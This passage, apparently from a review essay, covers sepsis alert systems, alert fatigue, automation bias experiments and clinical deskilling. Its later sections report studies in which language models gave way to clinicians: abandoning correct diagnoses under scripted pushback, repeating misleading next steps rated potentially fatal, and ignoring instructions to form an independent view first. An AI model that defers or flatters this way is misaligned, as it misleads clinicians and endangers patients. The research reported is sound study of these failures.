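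Most alerts from the new model would still be false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours.

The four sites also show that a better model doesn't guarantee more believable alerts. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, 0.92, while Oregon Health & Science University had 0.85. But 26% of the flagged patients in Oregon had sepsis, compared with 20% in Cleveland, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients. The imaginary checker in the first section was harmful for the same reason in a clinic where errors were rare.

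Two features of the study could have distorted its figures in opposite directions. Clinicians could see the alerts, and some may have ordered cultures and antibiotics because of them. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so an alert could make a patient more likely to be counted as having it. The study also counted patients whose sepsis was never treated as not having sepsis. Alerts on these patients, for whom a challenge would matter most, therefore counted as false.

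In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem by studying three Boston-area hospitals where the new model ran without showing its scores to staff. They used the standard version, with no local tuning. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, but 24 when they counted repeated predictions through the stay, as clinicians would see them. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Studies that count by stay credit the model for a patient's highest score before sepsis began, which clinicians could identify only in hindsight.

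TREWS has meanwhile become a commercial product. Cleveland Clinic (2025) had Bayesian Health's software in 13 hospitals by September 2025 and was adding more. The FDA cleared the device on 30 April 2026 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026), and company officials quoted in CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* call it the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The FDA's letter, which Innolitics (2026) reproduces, limits it to use alongside other evidence. Clearance doesn't establish whether TREWS itself helps patients, and in October 2026 Mirugwe was still citing the 2022 study as the evidence that it does.

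There is little randomised evidence on sepsis alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts and found that only three had measured effects on care or patients. One was a trial in a Thai hospital, where 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert and 60% without it, but the median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* summarises an emergency department trial of 598 patients in which the median wait fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. That trial combined the alert with an automatic message to a pharmacist, so much of the improvement may be due to the pharmacist.

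A pooled analysis of 18 studies, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, found 19% lower mortality with alerts than without (relative risk 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). Hospitals that install an alert often retrain their staff on sepsis at the same time, so some of that difference may be due to the training rather than the alert.

### Measuring alert fatigue

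Alert fatigue is hard to observe directly, so hospitals usually track the override rate (the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss or ignore), how long clinicians take to respond, and how many alerts they receive in a shift.

How often clinicians respond to sepsis alerts varies widely. Henry and colleagues cite earlier studies in which clinicians responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts, compared with 89% for TREWS. The most recent figure comes from Mirugwe, who writes that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. That figure deserves some caution because it is second-hand and the same article misreports the model's AUROC of 0.87 as the share of cases it identified.

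A high override rate can reflect good judgement rather than fatigue. Clinicians dismissed 62% of the TREWS alerts they judged, and about seven in eight of those dismissals concerned patients without sepsis. The remaining eighth, some 2,200 patients, had sepsis, and their alerts were wrongly dismissed. Henry and colleagues examined a stricter group, patients with sepsis who went on to need a substantial course of antibiotics and whose alert a clinician had judged within three hours. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of those 2,463 alerts, or 29%. A hospital that tracks only the overall override rate can't tell whether it rose because the software got worse or because staff stopped reading the alerts.

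Published studies rarely report alerts per shift, but their totals allow an estimate. The table counts each flagged patient once, so the true number of messages would be higher.

| System | Flagged patients per hospital per day | Share of them with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version, Michigan, 2018–19 | 22 | 12% |
| TREWS, five hospitals, 2018–20 | 9 | 25% |
| Epic, second version, Boston area, 2024 (silent) | 19 | 14.5% |

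These hospitals differ in size, the studies define sepsis differently, and the TREWS figure assumes all five hospitals used the system throughout. Even so, TREWS seems to have alerted clinicians less often, with a larger share of its alerts warranted.

### How false alerts teach clinicians to stop looking

If 12% of alerts from the first Epic model are right, a doctor new to a hospital that uses it has more than a one in four chance that the first ten alerts will all be false. With TREWS, where about 25% are right, the chance is around one in twenty. Fewer alerts are useful in the sense of revealing untreated sepsis. At a rate of one late-treated patient per 38 alerts, the doctor would need to check about 26 alerts to have an even chance of finding at least one such case. If each alert takes five minutes to check, that is over two hours of work.

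It is reasonable for doctors to ignore such alerts after seeing many false ones. But a doctor who closes alerts without reading them also misses the ones that correctly challenge a diagnosis, and may never find out. The software then no longer provides the benefit it was installed for.

The TREWS data partly fit this account. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if there had been many in the previous 24 hours. But those who had recently dealt with a TREWS alert were 22% more likely to evaluate the next one promptly, and less likely to dismiss a true one. So exposure alone doesn't cause fatigue, which may depend on whether earlier alerts were worth the clinicians' time. However, keen users who answered every alert would also produce this pattern.

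### What users say about trust

For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital. All of them preferred it to the alert it had replaced, which applied fixed rules and kept returning after the diagnosis was clear. One doctor called the old alert "irritating" because it prompted for another lactate test whenever anyone opened the chart, even after the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. Penda's clinicians in Kenya similarly complained about red alerts that did not reflect their reasons.

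Few of the users understood how TREWS worked, and some wrongly believed that it also applied fixed rules. Not understanding it bothered them less than the researchers had expected. They learned to trust it by watching what it did with different patients, hearing that a respected colleague used it, and reading about the patients its developers had tested it on. They also liked being able to ask the developers questions and have its sensitivity adjusted for their own unit.

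Clinicians cared a great deal about being able to check an alert at the bedside. After early feedback from them, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ damage before alerting, which shortened the warning time but gave doctors something they could verify. Several users said they would need trial evidence before acting on an alert that came before any symptoms. Without that evidence, they might be persuaded if they dismissed an alert and later learned that the patient did have sepsis. Hospitals could therefore tell clinicians what happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed.

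Some users also feared that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves, and some that regulators would use the software to impose treatment on patients who didn't need it. These views come from twenty people at one hospital, speaking to a team that included the system's developers, so we can't tell how common any of the views are. The twenty had also kept using the system, and people who gave up on an alert might see it differently.

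### Five remedies

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts but misses more cases of sepsis. Hospitals also can't easily borrow a good threshold from one another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 would have caught well under 60% of cases at Michigan and produced extra false alerts at Emory.

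Muting, a cruder version of the same idea, suppresses further alerts about a patient for some hours after each alert. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found far fewer alerts, but no improvement in the share that were correct. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to chance, because an early false alert could block later alerts just as the patient was becoming septic. That figure probably exaggerates the harm, because the muted hours after a correct alert seem to count as misses even though the clinician has already been warned. The risk from an early false alert is still real, since 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival.

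Tiered alerts interrupt clinicians only for the most serious cases, as the traffic-light colours do in Kenya. Wong and colleagues suggest that a sepsis score may suit a watchlist better than a pop-up, because over a whole stay only four to eight alerts are needed to find one case. A nurse or a team meeting could then separate the true alerts from the false ones, though Wong and colleagues did not test this. Some evidence supports sending alerts to someone other than the treating doctor. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study in which software called a hospital's rapid response team directly when a patient seemed to be deteriorating from any cause. Mortality was lower with the system in place, though this was again only an association. The approach may appeal partly because such a team has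 no working diagnosis to defend.

Testing a model silently before launch is easy and catches unexpected problems. The Boston-area hospitals could learn that they faced 24 false predictions for each true one before any doctor saw an alert. Silent testing can't show how doctors will respond to alerts, and it becomes difficult once a hospital relies on a model. Wong and colleagues, for example, would have liked to test both Epic versions silently side by side, but their hospitals needed live alerts for patient care.

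The least objectionable remedy is to remove alerts that don't work. The community hospital in the interview study switched off its rule-based alert when it introduced TREWS. But by August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model, while 95 were using the second.

### Two hospital doctors disagree

In 2026 two American hospital doctors set out opposing views in The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*. One of them, Patel, who works in Illinois, is worried about "an error of deference", not about doctors ignoring alerts. A banner warning of a high risk of sepsis appears before the doctor has taken a history, and the doctor starts by asking why the alert went off instead of what is wrong with the patient. Patel has seen doctors start antibiotics because an alert raised the possibility of infection, even though the clinical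 picture didn't clearly support it. Each decision looks defensible on its own, so nobody records an error.

Brodkin, who works in Kentucky, accepts that alerts influence doctors and thinks they often should. Tired, interrupted doctors are prone to anchoring and premature closure even without alerts, and an alert can make them reconsider. Alerts also make recognizing a deteriorating patient depend less on who is on duty.

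Neither doctor offers new data, and the TREWS figures partly support both. Clinicians confirmed about a quarter of the alerts on patients who turned out not to have sepsis, and some of those confirmations may reflect the deference Patel describes. They also dismissed more than a quarter of the alerts on patients who did have sepsis, which suggests that they don't routinely defer to the software.

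Much of the disagreement is about timing. Patel objects to an alert that arrives before the doctor has thought about the patient, because the doctor can anchor on it. Brodkin's defence works best for an alert that arrives when there is already a diagnosis to reconsider. A diagnosis checker has to wait for a recorded diagnosis, so it would avoid Patel's first objection. Patel's other complaint would still apply: doctors feel they must justify doing nothing once an alert is on the record. Brodkin considers that record a benefit because hospitals can learn from it.

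## Experiments with wrong advice: automation bias and its opposite

Hospital records can't settle the argument between Patel and Brodkin, because they seldom show what a doctor thought before the alert appeared, and experts may still disagree about whether the alert was right. Experiments avoid both problems. Researchers ask clinicians to judge cases with known answers, then give them advice that is sometimes wrong and see who changes their mind.

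### Counting switches in both directions

Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, set out the four combinations that can arise.

| | Clinician's first judgement is right | Clinician's first judgement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | The advice confirms it | The clinician should switch |
| **Advice is wrong** | The clinician should hold firm | Nothing prompts a second look |

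Automation bias is easiest to measure when a clinician switches from a right diagnosis to a wrong one after wrong advice. The opposite error is keeping a wrong diagnosis after right advice. Researchers need to count switches from right to wrong separately from switches from wrong to right, because the two cancel out in an overall accuracy score. If ten doctors correct a mistake and ten others abandon a right answer, accuracy stays the same, but ten patients have a wrong diagnosis they would not have had without the software.

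A diagnosis checker issues a challenge only when it disagrees with the clinician. The top right cell of the table therefore gives the uptake of correct challenges (a in the first section's formula), and the bottom left cell gives the uptake of false ones (b).

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure before genetic testing, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Participants first worked alone, then judged the same images again after a two-week break, this time with an estimate from software. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

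The wrong advice was the real output of a working cell-detection model, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, since direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells.

In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, participants moved across the 25% threshold to agree with the software. They changed from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38. Rosbach and colleagues therefore report an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560), in line with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other specialties. But the 560 include images on which the software was right and images the participant had already misjudged. The designer of a diagnostic checker needs to know how often users abandon a correct judgement when given wrong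 advice, and in this study that rate must be higher than 7%.

The software did more harm than good on this count, but the typical error in the estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results are possible because moving an estimate from 80% to 65% may bring it closer to the truth without changing any decision about testing.

Right-to-wrong switches were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. These wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under the countdown and 19.4 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. With only 19 widely scattered errors in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The evidence that people relied on the software more when rushed is firmer, but seeing it requires measuring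 how far people moved their estimates.

Researchers who study advice-taking use a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the software's estimate of 20% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

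The study uses this ratio to separate anchoring from automation bias. Anchoring is any pull towards the software's number, whether or not the number is right or the decision changes. The study counts automation bias only when a right decision becomes a wrong one. Someone who moves from 10% to 24% after the software suggests 40% has anchored heavily but is still below the 25% line. This is how participants could give the software nearly as much weight as their own first estimate (0.44 against 0.55 in a statistical model) and still cross the line to its side only 67 times.

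A sensible person would give a weight of about one half to an adviser who was as accurate as they were, so a weight near that isn't necessarily a bias. Better evidence of bias is that participants still moved towards the software's figure when it was further from the truth than their own, though they moved less.

Everyone worked alone first and with the software second, and no group repeated the images without it, which weakens all of these figures. A pathologist who estimates 27% at first and 23% two weeks later crosses the threshold without any help, so some of the 67 switches may be ordinary inconsistency. The two-week break was also long enough for people to forget their first answers, so they were probably making a fresh estimate with a number in front of them rather than defending a diagnosis they had just recorded.

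### Doctors with training in AI and a chatbot's planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025, that tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

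Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the errors did not affect accuracy in the other three, first-choice accuracy must have been about 29 points lower in the cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

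Wrong advice still misled some of these doctors after the course, but the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. The trial also had no group without advice, so the 14-point gap reflects both doctors being misled and the comparison group having three more correct answers available. The same problem affects a much-cited mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Its 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

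*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) shows why a comparison group that gets no advice matters. In the experiment, 69 American physicians, 25 of them radiologists, diagnosed chest X-rays with different kinds of help. The software diagnosed about two thirds of the images correctly.

| What the physician saw | Correct when the software was right | Correct when the software was wrong |
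|---|---|---|
| No advice | 45% | 24% |
| The software's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis, with the relevant area highlighted | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis, with four confirmed examples of the disease | 69% | 27% |

Accuracy was far lower when the software was wrong, but physicians without any advice (top row) did just as badly on those images, probably because they were hard for people too. The lower accuracy therefore does not by itself show severe automation bias. The figures for wrong advice are imprecise, with margins of about 15 points either way, so they don't rule out some harm. Other experiments do find harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which accuracy was significantly lower with wrong advice than with no advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which erroneous decision support raised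 the risk of a wrong judgement by 26%.

### Rejecting advice that is right

People usually adjust their judgements too little when someone disagrees with them, a habit psychologists call advice discounting. In research summarised by Rosbach and colleagues, the average weight of advice is about 0.3. People seem to give somewhat more weight to advice from software than from human advisers. General practitioners estimating cancer risk gave an AI system's advice a weight of about 0.54, close to the pathologists' figure.

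How much discounting costs depends on how good the advice is. If the clinician's errors and the software's are independent and neither leans in one direction, the best weight to give the software is:

best weight = (clinician's error)² / [(clinician's error)² + (software's error)²]

When the clinician and the software are equally accurate, the best weight for the software's advice is 0.5. A clinician who uses 0.3 loses little, because their error is 76% as large as it would be working alone, compared with 71% at the best weight. If the software's typical error is half the clinician's, the best weight is 0.8, which would reduce the clinician's error to 45% of its original size. A weight of 0.3 reduces it only to 72%. Discounting the software's advice therefore did little harm when diagnostic software was mediocre, but it does more harm as the software improves.

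A person can move a percentage estimate partway toward someone else's advice, but a clinician must either treat a patient for pulmonary embolism or not. A clinician who gives a challenge a little weight may therefore do exactly what they would have done without it, unless a modest doubt is enough to justify an intermediate step, such as a blood test or a scan. A challenge that proposes such a step lets a half-persuaded clinician act on that doubt.

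Experience and confidence make people less responsive to advice, whether it is right or wrong. Among the pathologists, each step up a four-band scale of experience lowered the weight given to the software by 0.06, so those with more than 15 years gave it about 0.18 less weight than those with under five. Participants who had been more confident when working alone also relied on it slightly less. This protects experts from bad advice, but Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that it may also lead them to underuse good advice. Confidence helps only if people are more confident when they are right, but in Kourtidis and colleagues' experiments on lists, the more certain physicians kept their first diagnosis whether or not it was correct.

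Confidence while using the software had the opposite association. The surer participants felt about an assisted estimate, the closer it tended to be to the software's. The study can't show whether agreeing with the software made them confident or confidence in the software made them agree. Either way, a hospital should not treat a clinician's confidence after seeing advice as independent support for that advice.

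Jussupow and colleagues studied the reasons behind these choices by having 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians think aloud as they diagnosed cases with a system that gave both correct and incorrect advice. Wrong decisions often came from physicians who failed to question their own reasoning or the system's. Some settled the conflict by what they believed about the software or themselves instead of going back to the patient's data, and others searched the data too superficially. A physician who relies on such beliefs can make either error, accepting wrong advice because "the computer is usually right" or rejecting correct advice because "these things are always wrong."

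### Explanations, confidence ratings and other countermeasures

Explaining the advice is the most popular remedy, but the early evidence was discouraging. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises an experiment in *JAMA* in which a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not reverse the loss. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that this happened even though the explanations showed the biased model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

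Later imaging studies mostly had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the software's prediction, and only to 88.5% when the software also highlighted the areas behind the prediction. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, the confirmed examples were meant to give physicians something they could check themselves. Accuracy was highest with these examples when the software was right, but no format raised accuracy much above a quarter when it was wrong.

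Language models can explain their advice in sentences, which might work better. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 cases to each of 101 American radiologists. Some worked alone, and the rest saw GPT-4's advice as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The bare diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

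When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its ranked list of diagnoses gave the same wrong answer in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw only the diagnosis and 30% for those who saw its step-by-step reasoning. This is surprising because doctors use differential diagnoses to avoid fixing on one answer. But the radiologists were not facing the same errors, because the model's reasoning reached the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, while the top entry on its list was right in only 65%. In cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the radiologists' accuracy was about 94% with the reasoning and 96% with the list. Much of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may therefore have come from better advice rather than from radiologists checking the advice more carefully. The radiologists also did not record an answer before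 seeing the advice, so some who gave the model's wrong answer might have given it anyway.

One trial had encouraging results from telling physicians how uncertain the advice is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the earlier Pakistani design with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again planting errors in three of six recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

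The traffic light averaged the ratings of three language models from different families rather than showing ChatGPT's rating of its own answers, so physicians were in effect getting three further opinions. Those models had to spot errors that a person had inserted, which may be easier than spotting a mistake that several models share. The overall score also doesn't show whether a cautious colour ever put physicians off good advice. Still, the trial suggests that a diagnosis checker could have other models review each challenge before a clinician sees it, and withhold those they reject.

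There is much less evidence on making clinicians commit to an answer first. Rosbach and colleagues list such "cognitive forcing" for future testing. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI (2026)* describes a teaching exercise in which second-year medical students ranked diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The exercise had no group that skipped the first ranking, so it can't show that committing first protected anyone. None of these experiments tested presenting the evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues' list came closest, but it gave reasons for each of five diagnoses, not evidence against the leading one. In the pneumonia example, a balanced message would mention the fever as well as the swollen leg.

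### What changes when the clinician has already decided

A challenge should reduce one form of automation bias, because the clinician already has an independent judgement to weigh against the advice. But people may still abandon an answer they have committed to. Radiologists in German breast screening accepted more than two fifths of the apparently false warnings about scans they had just called normal, although accepting a warning meant only that the scan went to a conference.

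Software that challenges diagnoses may also cause automation bias before it shows any message, because clinicians who expect it to catch their mistakes may search less carefully. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected significantly less when they expected AI support.

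The checker's benefit could disappear if clinicians became only slightly less careful. In the first section's example of a clinic where 10% of diagnoses were wrong, the checker reduced wrong diagnoses from 100 to 79 per 1,000. If the clinicians' own error rate rose to 13%, about 100 per 1,000 would again remain wrong after the checker was used. Every measure of the checker would still look good, because it would issue more correct challenges and clinicians would correct more errors.

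### The colonoscopy study and lost skill

Budzyń and colleagues studied the longer-term version of this problem, in which people get worse at a task because software usually helps them with it. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

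Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) or a cancer in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate on days without the software was 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

This finding does not prove that the software eroded the doctors' skill, because the patients and the pace of work may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to clear waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important because inspection time could strongly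 affect detection. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

Detection was also only 25.3% on days when the software was on, below the 28.4% that doctors had managed before they had it. In a randomised trial, the same product had raised detection by about a fifth. Either the doctors had lost so much skill in three months that the software could not make up for it or, as seems more likely, something else about the later period lowered detection on all days.

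A longer study suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, discusses research by Okumura and colleagues that followed one centre for three years and covered more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors' unaided detection did not decline, and those who had started with high detection rates improved. The study team included developers of the software, and neither study randomly assigned doctors to work with or without it, so the question is still open.

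Colonoscopy software points things out while the doctor is still looking. A diagnosis checker responds after the clinician has reached a working diagnosis, so it should give skills less opportunity to fade. The nearest direct evidence comes from Kenya, where clinicians who saw AI Consult's warnings triggered fewer of them over time. If expecting a warning had made these clinicians careless, they should have triggered more, though some may only have learned to satisfy the software.

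## Experiments on who gives a diagnosis first and who gives way

Clinicians often defer to software, but language models' answers also shift toward the clinician's diagnosis. A model that generates reasons to support a diagnosis already in the record, such as pneumonia, will rarely challenge it, and its agreement may reassure a clinician who is wrong.

General practice trainees in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, typically worked out their own view first and then asked an AI model to verify or challenge it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." A doctor who asks a model to check an assumption usually tells it what the assumption is, so the model may give way to the doctor.

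### The "tool to teammate" trial

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if the physician or the software goes first. They recruited 70 American physicians, nearly all internists and just over half residents. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The software, GPT-4 with custom instructions, analysed each case, then made a table showing where it and the physician agreed and differed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

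The researchers randomly assigned 27 physicians to read the model's opinion before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the chat and could revise their answers. Their first answers also served as the baseline for work without AI. Graders scored each answer without knowing where it came from, using a 19-point scale that covered the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against each condition, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

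| Who answered | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 146 | 75% |
| The same physicians after the model's opinion | 146 | 82% |
| Physicians who read the model's opinion first | 108 | 85% |
| The model alone | 30 | 87% or 90% |

The paper gives both figures for the model alone. Physicians scored significantly higher with the model than without it, whether they or the model gave an opinion first. The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a gap of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who read the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (1.1 to 16).

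Some of the seven-point gain among physicians who answered first may have come from reconsidering the case, because they answered every case twice and no group reconsidered its answers without the model. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The model was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. The transcripts suggested that it did not, so the researchers compared 29 cases from each group, drawn from two of the six written cases. When the model had the physician's answers, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 cases (48%). When it had only the case, its list included all three of a comparable physician's diagnoses in one case (3%).

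Such overlap isn't always a fault, since the physician's diagnoses may be good and the model's list could hold five. But a physician who takes the list for an independent second opinion will count the repetition as support for their own diagnoses.

### What a clinician's opinion does to a model's answer

Several of the same researchers then ran a much larger test without live clinicians. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, used 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models, some at several reasoning settings, which made 21 versions in all. Each version answered each case 20 times under three conditions:

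- with the case alone
- with the case and an expert's differential diagnosis and next steps, taken from the published discussion
- with the case and misleading input, in which the researchers deleted the right diagnosis from the expert's list and substituted next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose

When the input included a clinician's opinion, the model had instructions not to mimic it. Even so, the proportion of answers that shared at least three diagnoses with the expert rose from 65.8% to 93.5% once the model had the expert's list. For next steps, the proportion rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

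Expert input made all 21 versions more likely to list the right diagnosis, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Misleading input lowered that likelihood by an average of 5.4 points across the 21 versions, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of them.

The gain is weak evidence about the value of a clinician's knowledge. The expert's list contained the answer, so a model could improve simply by copying it, as Lopez and colleagues acknowledge. The list also added no facts about the patient. In a clinic, the doctor may know something that is not in the record, such as how long the leg has been swollen. This experiment did not measure the value of that knowledge.

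The average loss may understate the risk. Some models' training data may have included these published cases, which would help the models keep the right answer. The misleading list also left out the right diagnosis but included no argument against it.

Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the answers that physicians had written in the teammate trial, including 25 sets, from five cases, that missed the right diagnosis. In three of those cases, GPT-4o still listed the right diagnosis every time. In the fourth, its success rate fell from 100% to 77.5%. In the fifth, it listed the right diagnosis in 90% of runs on its own but in only 2.2% after reading answers that missed it, so it would rarely have challenged the physicians who were wrong.

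AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan rollout study, also runs on GPT-4o. This kind of copying may explain some of the green ticks it gave to diagnoses that raters considered wrong, but nobody has tested that.

The models also copied dangerous advice. Of the misleading next steps that physicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in 20 runs, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average across all versions from 32% to 5%, but also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps.

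A simpler remedy was to add a sentence before the clinician's opinion saying that the clinician was unsure. In the three models the researchers tested this way, the added sentence removed the loss from misleading input and kept the gain from expert input. A diagnosis checker could add such a sentence to every recorded diagnosis, however confident the clinician was. The remedy reliably put the right diagnosis back on the list, but in two of the three models it did little to restore that diagnosis to first place.

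### When the clinician argues

A clinician may argue back when challenged. Lopez and colleagues simulated this with a scripted clinician, after asking each model to choose one diagnosis from its list. If the model's choice was right, the scripted clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, with five supporting reasons. If the choice was wrong, the clinician argued for the right one.

| Model | Loss after misleading input, in points | Switched to the right diagnosis when the clinician was right | Abandoned the right diagnosis when the clinician was wrong |
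|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.8 | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.2 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | 11.7 | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 10.4 | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 3.9 | 11.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 1.7 to 4.4 | 26% to 28% | 6% to 7% |

GPT-4o gave in almost every time, so its agreement after an argument is almost no evidence that the clinician is right. GPT-5 with reasoning was about four times as likely to give in to a clinician who was right as to one who was wrong, so its agreement is better evidence. But it also kept about three quarters of its own wrong diagnoses.

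The way the clinician argued also mattered, but its effect differed between models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned the right diagnosis in 46% of runs when the clinician gave reasons and in 17% when the clinician only named another diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, abandoning the right diagnosis in 43% of runs when the clinician gave reasons and in 74% when the clinician did not. A hospital that changes models would therefore need to repeat this test. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

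The scripted clinician argued only once, whereas Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, challenged models' answers over three turns. They tested nine models on 800 medical exam and research questions and counted only those that a model had first answered correctly. By the third turn, GPT-4o had abandoned 16% of its correct answers after simple requests to check them, 58% after suggestions that another answer was safer, 63% after plausible but false physiological arguments, and 96% after a simulated chief of medicine disagreed. Across all four kinds of pressure, the steadiest model kept 92% of its correct answers and the least steady kept under 2%.

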